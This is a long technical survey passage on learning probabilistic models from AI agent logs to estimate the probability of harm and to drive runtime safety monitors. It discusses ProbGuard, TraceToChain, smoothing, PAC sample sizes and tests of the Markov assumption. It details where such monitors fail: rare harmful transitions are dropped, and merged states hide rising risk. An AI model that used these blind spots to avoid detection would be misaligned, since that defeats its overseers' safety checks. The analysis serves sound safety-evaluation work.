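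The paper reduces two chains, one with 57 states and one with 41, to seven states each so that people can read them. It reduces the first by keeping only the shortest paths to success, and the second by keeping the most probable transitions out of each state and merging groups of states that can all reach one another. This merging hid one step that was important for success. The reduced models are useful for explaining how the agent succeeds but unsuitable for computing probabilities.

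Lopez-Miguel and colleagues argue that their method can infer hidden states that capture relevant history, whereas earlier tools for agents need labels that already have the Markov property. Alergia can do this in principle, but 20 runs provide very little data. Each run passes through any node of the prefix tree at most once, so no node has more than 20 visits. At ε = 0.05, two nodes with the same label therefore pass the test unless some frequency differs by more than 0.6. So most of the 57 states probably reflect the variety of labels, not the agent's history.

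The probabilities are just as uncertain. For one machine, every path in the learned chain leads to success, so a model checker would return a success probability of 1. But an agent that fails in 14% of its runs has a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave model checking to future work.

The chains do contain useful information. A much smaller language model succeeded in 23 of 60 runs when the researchers used the chains to suggest one step at a time, compared with 1 of 60 without help. A chain's probabilities can be rough for this use, but it has to show which steps have led to success.

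### One state per activity

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) use no statistical test in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They also start from a prefix tree, but merge all histories that end in the same activity, which is usually the name of a tool or the type of a message. This gives one state per activity, plus a start state. All three histories in the table of U nodes would share a state, however many runs there were. The result is a directly-follows graph, a term from process mining (the analysis of business event logs) for a graph that shows which activities have directly followed which. Finally, the program deletes every transition that occurred only once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

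Cho and colleagues applied this method to twelve public datasets and compared it with Alergia and RPNI. RPNI is an older algorithm that needs examples of impossible behaviour as well as possible behaviour. Without examples of impossible behaviour, it can merge very little, and it reached a two-minute time limit on most datasets.

| Dataset | Type of task | Traces | States | States, Alergia | States, RPNI | Failure prediction (AUROC) |
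|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | coding | 500 | 10 | 10 | 11,631 | 0.703 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 25 | 35 | 59,510 | 0.799 |
| WebArena | web | 8,337 | 25 | 149 | 382 | 0.903 |
| AgentNet | desktop | 5,000 | 25 | 45 | 62,495 | 0.890 |
| OSWorld | desktop | 2,166 | 27 | 31 | 38,232 | 0.774 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 800 | 18 | 23 | 6,506 | 0.864 |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 25 | 14,249 | 0.779 |
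| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 75 | 63,897 | 0.941 |
| ATBench | safety tests | 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 899 | 0.894 |
| Who_and_When | several agents | 184 | 9 | 12 | 971 | – |
| Mind2Web | web | 500 | 8 | 8 | 476 | – |
| GUI-Odyssey | mobile apps | 7,735 | 7 | 24 | 21,255 | – |

The last column gives the AUROC of a classifier that predicts whether a run will fail. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. For each state, the classifier uses features such as how often the run visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. It also uses several measures of how improbable the run's transitions were. Three datasets have no score because they lack usable outcome labels.

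It is less clear how much of this success comes from the states. On SWE-agent, simple statistics such as the run's length and its activity counts scored 0.720, while the full method scored 0.799. In another comparison, which used the same type of classifier for both, features of the whole sequence scored 0.793 and features of the individual states scored 0.813. Also, "failure" usually means that the agent did not complete its task, and only ATBench has safety labels.

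Cho and colleagues also tested a simple alarm on SWE-agent runs, using two rules about repeated and distinct states. The alarm fired after 32% of a run on average. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.904. But 84% of these runs fail, so an alarm on every run would have scored 0.914.

Alergia's models had up to six times as many states. Cho and colleagues consider this a disadvantage because it leaves fewer visits to each state. When they gave the same classifier features based on Alergia's states, it did worse on eight of nine datasets and equally well on the ninth. On telecom, for example, it scored 0.748 instead of 0.923. This is good evidence that small models help a classifier, but it does not show that they give better estimates of the probability of harm, because Alergia may have added some of its states where different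 histories led to different futures.

### Why high replay fitness is not enough

Cho and colleagues evaluate the models themselves mainly by replay fitness. They run each held-out trace through the model, record the share of its steps that the model allows, and average over the traces. Average fitness was 1.000 on ten datasets, 0.999 on SWE-agent and 0.997 on OSWorld.

A model can get high fitness by allowing everything. EDSM, another algorithm in the comparison, merged all histories into a single state that accepts any sequence, and scored 1.000 on every dataset in the full comparison. The models of Cho and colleagues, by contrast, rejected at least 99.9% of traces with shuffled steps on the eight labelled datasets of real traces. Their high fitness therefore shows that they contain nearly all the steps that agents take in new runs, since they don't achieve it by allowing arbitrary orders.

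But fitness does not depend on the probabilities. If the database agent does harm in U with probability 0.1 and the learned chain has 0.001, every trace still replays perfectly, but the computed probability of harm from W is 0.03% instead of 3.0%. On tau2-bench, Cho and colleagues built separate models from the successful and the failed runs and found exactly the same states and transitions in both, with only the frequencies differing. Fitness by itself therefore predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

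Fitness is equally insensitive to a missing transition if that transition is rare. Suppose one run in the training log ended with the agent deleting a table directly after a query, and no other run did any harm. The program drops this transition because it occurred only once and other activities also follow queries. If the same deletion happens at the end of one 20-step run among 400 held-out runs, fitness falls by 0.000125 and still rounds to 1.000. The model no longer contains a path to harm, so a model checker would compute the probability of harm as 0.

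## Estimating the probabilities and how many traces they need

Whichever method supplies the states, the usual estimate of the probability of moving from state s to state t is n_st/n_s, where n_s is the number of times the agent left s and n_st is the number of times it went from s to t. A transition that leads to harm may never occur in a small log, and its estimated probability is then zero.

Suppose the developer of the database agent records 30 runs. In the original chain one run in 33 does harm, so 30 runs contain no harm at all with probability (32/33)^30, or 0.40. Such a log might have these counts:

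| From | to W | to U | to D | to H | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 54 | 9 | 28 | – | 91 |
| U | 7 | – | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The estimates for W are 0.59, 0.10 and 0.31, close to the true values of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. But the estimates for U are 7/9, 2/9 and 0. The fitted chain has no transition into H, so a model checker computes a harm probability of exactly 0 from both W and U.

The log contains only nine visits to U. If each has a 10% chance of harm, all nine pass without harm with probability 0.9^9, or 0.39. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the general form of this calculation, in which a transition with probability p stays unseen in y visits with probability (1 − p)^y. To have a 95% chance of seeing a transition, the developer needs 29 visits to the state if the transition has probability 0.1, and 2,995 if it has probability 0.001. An average run visits U only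 0.3 times, so 2,995 visits would take about 9,900 runs.

### Adding counts for transitions that never occurred

A common remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds a constant α to the count of every possible transition. If state s has k possible next states, the estimate becomes

(n_st + α)/(n_s + kα)

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use α = 1 in ProbGuard. From U the database agent can go to W, D or H, so the smoothed estimates are 8/12, 3/12 and 1/12. From W they are 55/94, 10/94 and 29/94. The model checker now computes a harm probability of 2.6% from W and 10.1% from U.

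These figures happen to be close to the true 3.0% and 12.1%, but they come from the added counts and not from data. Other constants give very different results for the same 30 runs:

| Constant added | Transitions that receive it | Harm from W | Harm from U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | the six possible ones | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 | the six possible ones | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| 10 | the six possible ones | 10.0% | 30.0% |
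| 1 | all eight from W and U | 5.5% | 12.0% |

The last row follows *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, which adds 1 to the count of every transition from a non-terminal state, including those that never occurred. This gives the agent a small chance of going directly from W to H. Because the agent visits W so often, the computed risk from W doubles.

Smoothing also has a Bayesian interpretation. Adding 1 to each count gives the posterior mean if the analyst considers all possible rows of probabilities equally likely before seeing any data. For U, that prior implies an expected harm probability of one third. Few developers would defend that figure for their own agent, yet with nine visits the prior still has a large effect on the estimate.

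The posterior distribution at least shows how little evidence the log provides. The 95% credible interval for the step from U to H runs from 0.2% to 28%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports such intervals for its fitted chains. Their median width is about 0.11 in each of its seven frameworks, and the widest interval in each has a width between 0.24 and 0.34. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) avoid credible intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for an unknown system.

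Smoothing distorts the results most in a chain whose runs never end. The kitchen model has no "finished" state, and a run can reach the unsafe state from any other state. If smoothing gives every permitted transition a positive probability, the computed probability of eventual harm is 1, even if the agent never left the stove on in a million logged steps. To get a useful answer, the engineer has to add a terminal state or compute the probability of harm within a limited number of steps.

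### A fitted chain repeats the observed share of harmful runs

If the probabilities are estimated without smoothing, and every recorded run starts in the same state and continues until it reaches a terminal state, then the fitted chain's probability of harm from the start is exactly the share of recorded runs that ended in harm. This is the most important result, and it can be calculated without a model checker.

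The proof compares the average number of visits to each state in the log with the expected number in the chain. Let the log contain n runs, and let v(s) = n_s/n be the average number of visits per run to a non-terminal state s. Each visit to a state t either begins a run or follows a recorded transition into t. So n_t equals the sum of n_st over all s, plus n if t is the start state. Dividing by n, and using the fact that n_st = n_s P̂(s, t), where P̂ is the estimated probability, gives

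v(t) = [1 if t is the start state, otherwise 0] + Σ_s v(s) P̂(s, t)

The expected numbers of visits in the fitted chain satisfy the same equations. The equations have only one solution because every recorded visit was eventually followed by a terminal state, so the fitted chain can reach a terminal state from any state. So v(s) is also the expected number of visits to s in the chain.

A run enters H at most once, so the probability of harm equals the expected number of entries into H:

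Σ_s v(s) P̂(s, H) = Σ_s (n_s/n)(n_sH/n_s) = (Σ_s n_sH)/n

The sum on the right counts the recorded runs that ended in H, which completes the proof.

The proof does not assume that the agent has the Markov property, so the fitted chain will reproduce the observed share of harmful runs even if an engineer chooses the states badly. The chain therefore adds nothing to a simple count for estimating how often a run does harm. In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) compared learned chains with direct sampling on benchmark systems and found that learning may be less effective in the same amount of time.

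The equality fails for many other questions. In the 30-run log, the fitted chain gives a probability of 9/37 that a run ever visits U, which corresponds to 7.3 runs out of 30. The actual number of runs that visited U is a whole number, so the chain's probability cannot match the observed fraction. The chain assumes that a run returning from U to W is as likely to visit U again as a new run is to visit it, which may not be true of the log. The equality also fails with smoothing, or if the recording stops before some runs have ended.

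A chain is useful when the developer wants to know the risk from the agent's current state or the effect of changing one transition. But the answers depend on the choice of states.

### How many runs one probability needs

Since the fitted chain gives the observed share of harmful runs, the standard theory for estimating a proportion applies. By Hoeffding's inequality, which is also known in this setting as the Okamoto bound, the observed share is within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ if the number of runs is at least

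n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this gives 184.4, so the developer needs 185 runs, regardless of the number of states. But the runs must be independent, the developer must fix their number in advance, and the tasks must come from the same mixture the agent will face in use. By default, ProbGuard's learning algorithm draws its inputs uniformly, so its guarantee applies to that distribution, which may differ from what users ask for.

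Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, a probability near one half, and is wasteful when harm is rare. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend two alternatives, one of which, the Clopper-Pearson interval, is narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1. It excludes a probability if the observed count, or one even further from what that probability predicts, would have a chance below δ/2. With δ = 0.05 and no harmful runs, the upper limits are:

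| Harmless runs | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| 185 | 10.0% | 2.0% |

The textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when there are no harmful runs, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Software often has similar problems. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that many tools use statistical methods that give wrong results more often than their stated error rates.

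The 185 runs are enough only for estimates about a run from the start. They contain about 56 visits to U, which guarantee an error of at most 0.18 in the estimated chance of harm at the next step from U. To estimate all six transitions from W and U to within 0.1 with 95% confidence overall, the developer could allow each estimate a sixth of the 5% error probability. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 275 visits to each state, or about 900 runs for U.

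### How small errors add up over a long run

Even if every transition probability is accurate to within 0.1, the computed probability of harm may not be. An error in a row of the table affects the result once for every visit to that state. If P and h are the true transition and harm probabilities, and P̂ and ĥ are the learned ones, then for a run from the start state

ĥ(start) − h(start) = Σ_s v(s) Σ_t [P̂(s, t) − P(s, t)] ĥ(t)

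where v(s) is now the expected number of visits in the true chain. Suppose the learned database chain has 0.11 instead of 0.10 for the step from U to H, and 0.19 instead of 0.20 for the step from U to D. A run visits U 0.303 times on average, so the harm probability from W is too high by 0.303 × 0.01, or 0.3 percentage points.

The effect is much larger in a slow chain, one that stays in the same state for a long time. For example, an agent waiting for a reply might check for it at every step, and each time keep waiting with probability 0.998, finish correctly with probability 0.001 or do harm with probability 0.001. The true probability that it eventually does harm is 50%. If the learned chain has 0.0015 for finishing and 0.0005 for harm, the computed probability is 25%. Errors of only 0.0005 have this effect because the agent spends an average of 500 steps in the waiting state.

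*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses an approximate version of the formula to predict the effect of small design changes. Its worst-case error bound grows with the square of the expected number of remaining steps. This bound is looser than necessary. Because no probability ĥ(t) can exceed 1, the error grows at most in proportion to that number.

### Guarantees for one property and for all of them

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues base ProbGuard's guarantees on two existing theorems about learned Markov chains, one for a single property and one for a whole class of properties at once. Both theorems give "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, meaning that the error is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ.

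The single-property theorem is about the probability that a system fails before it returns to its start state. For an agent, the start state can be a separate state that occurs once, at the beginning of each run, which makes this the probability that a run does harm. The theorem relies on the same equality between the fitted chain's probability and the observed share, so it needs no more runs than direct counting.

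The all-properties theorem covers "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" formulas whose parts are conditions in computation tree logic (CTL). CTL resembles PCTL, but its conditions refer to all paths or to some path instead of probabilities. A developer can learn one chain and choose the properties afterwards, but the traces must visit every state enough times. The number of visits needed depends on a quantity called the conditioning number.

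The conditioning number, B, measures how slowly runs of the chain become either certain to reach a target or unable to reach it. For a given target, such as H, consider the group of states from which reaching the target is possible but not certain. In the database chain, these are W and U. Let ℓ be the smallest number of steps within which a run can leave the group from every state in it, and let c be the lowest probability, over those states, of leaving within ℓ steps. B is the largest value of ℓ/c over all possible targets.

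From both W and U, the database agent enters D or H in the next step with probability 0.3, so ℓ/c is 1/0.3, or 3.3. No other target gives a larger value, so B is 3.3. For the agent that waits for a reply, B is 1/0.002, or 500. If the learned chain has the right set of transitions and the absolute errors in each row add up to at most η, the error in any covered probability is at most B × η.

To keep that error below ε, each row has to be more accurate by a factor of B, and this takes B² times as many visits. The theorem's exact factor is (1.1B)², because it allows smoothing to add up to a tenth of the sampling error. For the database agent the two guarantees compare as follows, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

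| | Single-property theorem | All-properties theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | counts | smoothed counts |
| Covers | harm in a run from the start | all formulas of the types above |
| Requires | every run ends, in failure or back at the start | the exact set of possible transitions |
| Runs needed | 185 | about 9,000 |

The larger number comes from the roughly 2,700 visits to U that the all-properties theorem requires. The gap is often smaller. In experiments published with the theorems, four of five test systems needed 4.3 to 7 times as many recorded steps for all properties as for one. The fifth needed far more data because it had a very rare state, in which all nine components of a machine had failed, and a guarantee for every property must cover what happens after that failure.

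Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) proved in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* that the amount of data needed to learn a whole chain from a single long recording necessarily depends on how fast the chain forgets where it started and how much time it spends in its rarest state.

No finite log can give the same guarantee for every formula of linear temporal logic. A long enough formula can distinguish a transition probability of 0.6 from one of 0.601, for example by describing how often the transition occurs in the first ten million steps. This is consistent with Mao and colleagues' convergence theorem, which guarantees that the error for each formula vanishes as the log grows. At any given log size, some formulas still have a large error.

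The all-properties theorem also cannot be used to detect a missing transition, because it assumes the developer already knows which transitions have a positive probability. ProbGuard uses the transitions its domain rules permit, which may include some that the agent never makes, such as the step from W to H that doubled the risk in the smoothed database chain.

### ProbGuard's numbers

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each of ProbGuard's chains from 30 traces. They also measured the conditioning numbers of the learned chains and worked out how many traces the guarantees require for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

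| Domain | Conditioning number | Guarantee | Traces required | Traces used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household agent | 1.0 to 481 | all properties | 530 to 100,000 | 30 |
| Driving | 10^7 to 10^8 | single property | 185 to 1,016 | 30 |

The household agent moves steadily through its task, picking up an object, opening a cupboard and putting the object inside, so most questions are settled quickly. The car, by contrast, has a probability above 99.9% of staying in the same abstract state from one control cycle to the next, and transitions to other states have probabilities below 0.00001. With a conditioning number of 10^7, the all-properties theorem would require more than 5 × 10^15 visits to every state, which is over 17 million years of driving per state at ten control cycles per second. The researchers therefore dropped smoothing for the car and used the single-property theorem.

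That theorem's guarantee applies to the probability of harm from the start of a run, whereas ProbGuard repeatedly computes the probability from the car's current state. In a rarely visited state, the estimate may rest on a few observations even if the log contains many traces. The theorem would therefore support a statement about how often a scenario ends in a violation, but not the individual warnings within it.

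Two of the required trace counts are also hard to reconcile with the formulas. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the single-property formula never gives more than 185 traces, but the researchers give 1,016 without explaining why. For the household agent, a conditioning number of 481 implies more than 12 million visits to each state. With 100,000 traces, the agent would have to visit each state over 120 times per task. The number of traces needed at the upper end is therefore probably much higher than the table indicates.

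Both theorems use a refinement of Hoeffding's inequality that requires fewer runs when the estimate is close to 0 or 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues call this refinement the "Chen bound" and consider its correctness unclear. A cautious developer can use Hoeffding's inequality itself, which requires 185 runs for a single property, whatever the result.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues chose 30 traces to test whether the monitor gives useful warnings with a realistic amount of data, and they do not claim that their learned chains meet the guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 runs guarantee an error of at most 0.25 in a probability estimated from the start of a run. A chain with errors that large may still rank dangerous states above safe ones, which can be enough for a warning, but it cannot support a claim that the risk is below a few per cent.

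### When the tolerable risk is one in a thousand

The 185 runs would also be too few for most safety requirements. If the owner of the database tolerates harm in one run out of 1,000, an absolute error of 0.1 is a hundred times that limit. Even if the learned chain gives a harm probability of 0, the true value could be 0.1 under the guarantee. Over 10,000 runs, that would mean 1,000 damaged databases, when the owner accepts only 10.

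Reducing ε to 0.001 raises the Hoeffding sample size to about 1.84 million runs, or $184,000 at ten cents each. Testing only whether the risk exceeds the limit is much cheaper. If the true probability of harm were 0.001 or higher, the chance of seeing no harm in 2,995 runs would be less than 5%. These runs would cost about $300. A test that allows one harmful run needs about 4,700 runs. Sequential tests can stop earlier when the evidence is clear.

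The agent has to be much safer than the limit to pass such a test reliably. If its true harm probability were 0.0005, half the limit, it would complete 2,995 runs without harm only 22% of the time. At 0.0001, it would do so 74% of the time.

A developer who can stage rare situations in a sandbox can use the structure of the chain to reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an agent holds unconfirmed write access only once in 100 runs, and can do harm only in that state. The overall risk per run is then below 0.001 if the chance of harm per visit is below 0.1. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 staged visits without harm, instead of 2,995 ordinary runs without harm. The developer still needs ordinary runs to estimate how often the state occurs. Unlike a simple count of harmful runs, this calculation depends on the Markov property, which here means that an agent placed directly in that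 state must behave like one that reached it in the course of its work.

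## When the states leave out relevant history

Suppose an agent calls an unreliable tool, and in every logged run it tries exactly three times before moving on. If all tries share one state, each run leaves that state three times and returns to it twice. The learned chain therefore has a self-loop, a transition from a state to itself, with probability 2/3. The chain gives four or more tries a probability of (2/3)³, or about 0.30, although the agent never makes a fourth try.

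Another agent makes one try in half of its runs and five in the other half. Its runs also average three tries, so the learned self-loop probability is again 2/3. The chain therefore estimates the probability of five or more tries as (2/3)⁴, or about 0.20, when it is actually 0.50. If a fifth failed try locks every user out of the database, a developer who relies on the chain's estimate underestimates that risk by more than half.

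The two agents behave differently but produce the same chain. A million more runs would leave the self-loop at 2/3, because 2/3 is the correct average for that state. The error comes from merging situations with different futures. Merged states keep the Markov property if every situation in a state has the same chance of moving to each state of the model. The one-or-five agent doesn't meet this condition, because its chance of another try is 1/2 after the first try, 1 after the second, third and fourth, and 0 after the fifth.

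If the lockout has its own terminal state, the chain correctly computes a 0.50 probability of lockout from the start, because a fitted chain reproduces the observed share of harmful runs. But it computes the same 0.50 after every try, while the true risk rises to 1 once the agent makes a second try, so a runtime monitor that uses this chain would miss the increase.

PAC bounds do not cover this error. ProbGuard defines correctness by comparing the learned chain with a true Markov chain over the same abstract states, and neither retry agent has such a chain. The theorem's conclusion therefore does not apply to these agents, even when a log contains enough visits to meet the theorem's requirement. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call the Markov assumption a primary threat to the validity of their results, and mention that coarse states can miss delayed effects. A bound on the share of harmful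 runs from the start still holds, since it requires only independent runs.

### Comparing one step of memory with two

The developer can test the assumption on the log. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a pipeline for this. The pipeline describes each step of a run by features such as tool type, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps into states. After estimating the transition probabilities, TraceToChain applies two tests and accepts the chain only if it passes both.

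The order test compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the current state and the one before it. The second-order chain always fits the log at least as well, so the test uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the log-likelihoods of the two chains, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities they give to the log, and let k₁ and k₂ be their numbers of free parameters. The difference in AIC is

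ΔAIC = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

TraceToChain rejects the first-order chain if ΔAIC is negative. For n runs of the three-try agent, ΔAIC is 2 − 1.05n if the start of a run counts as a previous state, so two runs are enough to reject it. For the one-or-five agent, ΔAIC is 2 − 0.18n, so it takes 12 runs.

A rejection does not mean that the second-order chain is right. This is how the computed probabilities change as the chain remembers more states:

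| States remembered, including the current one | Three-try agent: four or more tries | One-or-five agent: five or more tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Truth | 0 | 0.50 |

For the one-or-five agent, extra memory achieves very little until the chain can remember all five tries.

A small log can also cause the order test to accept a first-order chain that leaves out relevant history. With 25 states and two final outcomes, a full first-order chain has 650 free parameters and a full second-order chain has 16,250. If the test counts all of them, it rejects the first-order chain only when the second-order chain improves the log-likelihood by more than 15,600.

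TraceToChain's other test compares the number of steps successful runs take in the log with the distribution computed from the chain. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If finishing counts as success, the gap is 0.56 for the three-try agent and 0.30 for the one-or-five agent, so a few dozen runs would be enough to detect the mismatch in both cases. However, the test cannot detect a dependence on history that changes an agent's route without changing how many steps successful runs take.

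*Measuring the Unmeasurable* applied both tests to synthetic logs. On 30 logs generated from a first-order chain with five states, neither test rejected the first-order model. On 15 logs generated from a second-order chain, the order test rejected the first-order model every time, with ΔAIC between −1540 and −1310, but the success-time test never did. A developer who checks only success times could therefore accept a first-order model that is clearly wrong.

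The paper's main validation uses 400 synthetic traces for each of seven agent frameworks. A program generated the traces from Markov chains designed to resemble the frameworks, and added noise to the features. For each framework, TraceToChain learned a chain from half of the traces and predicted the other half. For any number of steps up to 50, the predicted share of runs that had succeeded was within 0.053 of the observed share, and the lowest p-value in the success-time test was 0.78. This shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but, as the paper acknowledges, it provides no evidence that real agents behave like Markov chains. The public dataset behind the seven frameworks lacks the step-by-step features that TraceToChain needs, and the paper leaves tests on recorded agent runs to future work.

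### Testing each state and action separately

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) learns a decision process instead of a chain, as the basis for a shield. This assumes less about the agent, which may use its whole transcript to choose an action as long as the result depends only on the current state and the action. If the tool fails equally often on every try, both retry agents meet this condition, because the number of tries is then the agent's choice. However, a decision process alone gives only the lowest and highest probabilities of harm, not the probability for this particular agent.

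A decision process can still omit relevant history. In the invented log of the database agent, a third of writes did harm at first, but eight of 12 did harm after two refusals. Perhaps the agent writes different things once the user has refused twice. A model with a single action "write" would average the two rates of harm.

Baheri and Wei test whether the previous state still helps to predict the next one once the current state and action are known. For each combination of state and action with enough data, a likelihood-ratio test compares the outcomes after different previous states. A standard correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of rejections that are false to 5%. They also measure the largest difference between two such outcome distributions, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. To see how large a difference can arise by chance,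 they shuffle the previous states and measure again.

The researchers used two simulated environments, a grid with a forbidden area and a file-system sandbox whose states record facts such as whether the agent has confirmation for a change. They then deleted the confirmation predicate from the sandbox model to see whether the test would detect the omission.

| Model | Context compared | Combinations tested | Rejected | Largest difference | 95% limit under shuffling |
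|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | previous state | 160 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | previous state | 15 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sandbox without confirmation | previous state | 7 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Grid | previous state and action | 0 | – | – | – |
| Sandbox | previous state and action | 16 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Sandbox without confirmation | previous state and action | 7 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

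The test detected that the predicate had been deleted. Without the predicate, confirmed and unconfirmed situations share a state, and the previous state helps indicate which one the agent is in. Adding the previous action to the context made the measured difference much larger but halved the number of rejections, because each context then had less data. On the grid, adding it left no combination with enough data to test.

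The test did not reject the complete models, but this is weaker evidence. Both simulators draw their results from fixed probabilities, so there was probably nothing to find. Baheri and Wei say that their test "can refute a predicate set, never certify one". It covers only situations that occur in the log, and it misses any dependence that the chosen context does not reveal. For example, the database agent can enter U only from W, so every visit to U has the same previous state and the test has nothing to compare there. To detect two earlier refusals, the test would have to look at least four states back.

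A developer who adds predicates after a rejection should also use a fresh log for the final safety bound. The guarantee does not apply if the developer uses the same data to choose the states and to certify them.

### Paying for a known departure

Baheri and Wei also allow for some dependence on history. The developer declares a number η, the most by which an action's outcome distributions can differ between two histories that share a state. The upper bound on the probability of harm within T steps then rises by at most Tη/2. The factor of one half arises because any probability added to one outcome must come from another, so in the worst case each step moves η/2 of probability from a safe outcome to a harmful one.

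This term grows quickly. The sandbox runs last up to ten steps and have a risk limit of 5%, so an η of 0.01 could use up the whole limit. The difference of 0.08 measured with the complete predicates is within the range of chance, but it could add 0.42. On the grid, with 16 steps and a measured difference of 0.14, the term exceeds 1, so the bound may be useless. The measured difference could also underestimate η, because the theorem needs the maximum over all possible histories and the test compares only previous states.

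For the database agent's writes, the chance of harm rises from 1/3 to 2/3 after two refusals, so η is at least 2/3 and the term grows by 1/3 per step. A tolerance can cover small leftover effects, but an effect this large needs a predicate.

### How much history helps in recorded traces

Cho and colleagues provide the best available evidence on recorded agents. Their automata have one state per activity. In an appendix, they estimate how uncertain the next activity is given the previous ones. If the activities formed a first-order Markov chain, this conditional entropy would not fall any further once the most recent activity was known.

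| Dataset | No context | 1 activity | 2 activities | 3 activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 2.16 bits | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith | 1.98 bits | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web | 1.69 bits | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Most of the drop in uncertainty comes from knowing the last activity. But on SWE-agent, also knowing the activity before it removes a quarter of the remaining uncertainty. By a rough calculation, this improves the log-likelihood by about 20,000 over some 110,000 steps, while a full second-order chain adds at most about 13,000 parameters. TraceToChain's order test would therefore reject a chain with one state per activity.

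The other two datasets provide less evidence about agents at work. Cho and colleagues classify SWE-smith as synthetic, and Mind2Web consists of demonstrations. The rise from 0.74 to 0.79 on Mind2Web must also be an estimation error, since more context cannot increase the true uncertainty.

An agent's next activity probably depends on more than the last two. On held-out SWE-agent traces, the one-activity model had a prediction loss of 1.07 bits per step, compared with 0.69 for a logistic regression on the last seven activities. Averaged over five datasets, the loss fell from 0.93 to 0.75. A small recurrent neural network that could use up to 50 activities reached 0.51 on SWE-agent, although with a different split of the data. Cho and colleagues describe the network as within 0.05 bits of the logistic regression, their best seven-activity model, but the gap between these SWE-agent figures is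 0.18 bits.

Models that predicted the next activity better did not predict failure better. When Cho and colleagues based their measures of improbable behaviour on two activities instead of one, the average AUROC for failure fell by 0.021. One activity may be enough to rank runs by risk, even if it is too little for accurate probabilities. A monitor needs the correct probability of harm from a given state, and none of these experiments tests whether the computed probability is correct.

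### Which agents have finitely many states

Adding more history to the states can make a finite model exact only if the agent's behaviour has a finite description in the first place. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, relate this to the agent's memory. They treat an agent as a finite control program with some form of memory and a random component, such as a language model, that chooses among the permitted actions. Their results concern the set of possible traces:

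| Memory | Set of possible traces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| bounded | regular: a finite-state machine can recognise it | an agent that sees only its last 20 messages, each of limited length |
| strict calls and returns | context-free: recognising it may require a stack | an agent that delegates to subagents, which can delegate further |
| unbounded reading and writing | recursively enumerable: a general computer program can list it | an agent that keeps notes in files of any length |

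If agents have unbounded memory, no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it can reach an unsafe state. Limiting the number of steps avoids this problem because only finitely many abstract traces are then possible.

The bounded-memory result is little practical help for learning, because even a short text buffer has far too many possible contents for the developer to learn an exact model. The theorem also describes only which traces are possible, not how probable they are. Both retry agents have regular sets of traces, but the chain with a single retry state is wrong for both.

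### Adding history and what it costs

The simplest remedy for the retry agents is to add a counter to the state that records the number of the current try. The learned chain is then exact for both agents, and the one-or-five agent needs only four additional states. By contrast, a ten-state chain extended to track the last five states has up to 100,000 combinations to learn. The counter adds few states because the developer already knows which part of the history matters.

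The counter has to be in the state before the program estimates the probabilities. ProbGuard uses another kind of counter for traffic rules such as stopping within 100 control cycles of a yellow light. A countdown with 103 states runs alongside the learned chain and records how much time is left. This lets the model checker evaluate the rule, but the learned probabilities stay the same at every point of the countdown. If a developer added a counter to the retry chain this way, the chain would still give five or more tries a probability of 0.20.

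Even a short counter can require many more runs. Suppose the database agent's states distinguish zero, one, and two or more earlier refusals. If the original transition probabilities apply, a run visits U after at least two refusals only 0.009 times on average, compared with 0.303 visits to U in total. Collecting 275 of these rarer visits would take about 30,000 runs, instead of the 900 needed for 275 visits to U overall. At ten cents a run, that is $3,000 instead of $90. Adding a yes-or-no predicate can have a similar effect, because it can double the number of states, and when it splits a state in two, the rarer one may receive very few visits.

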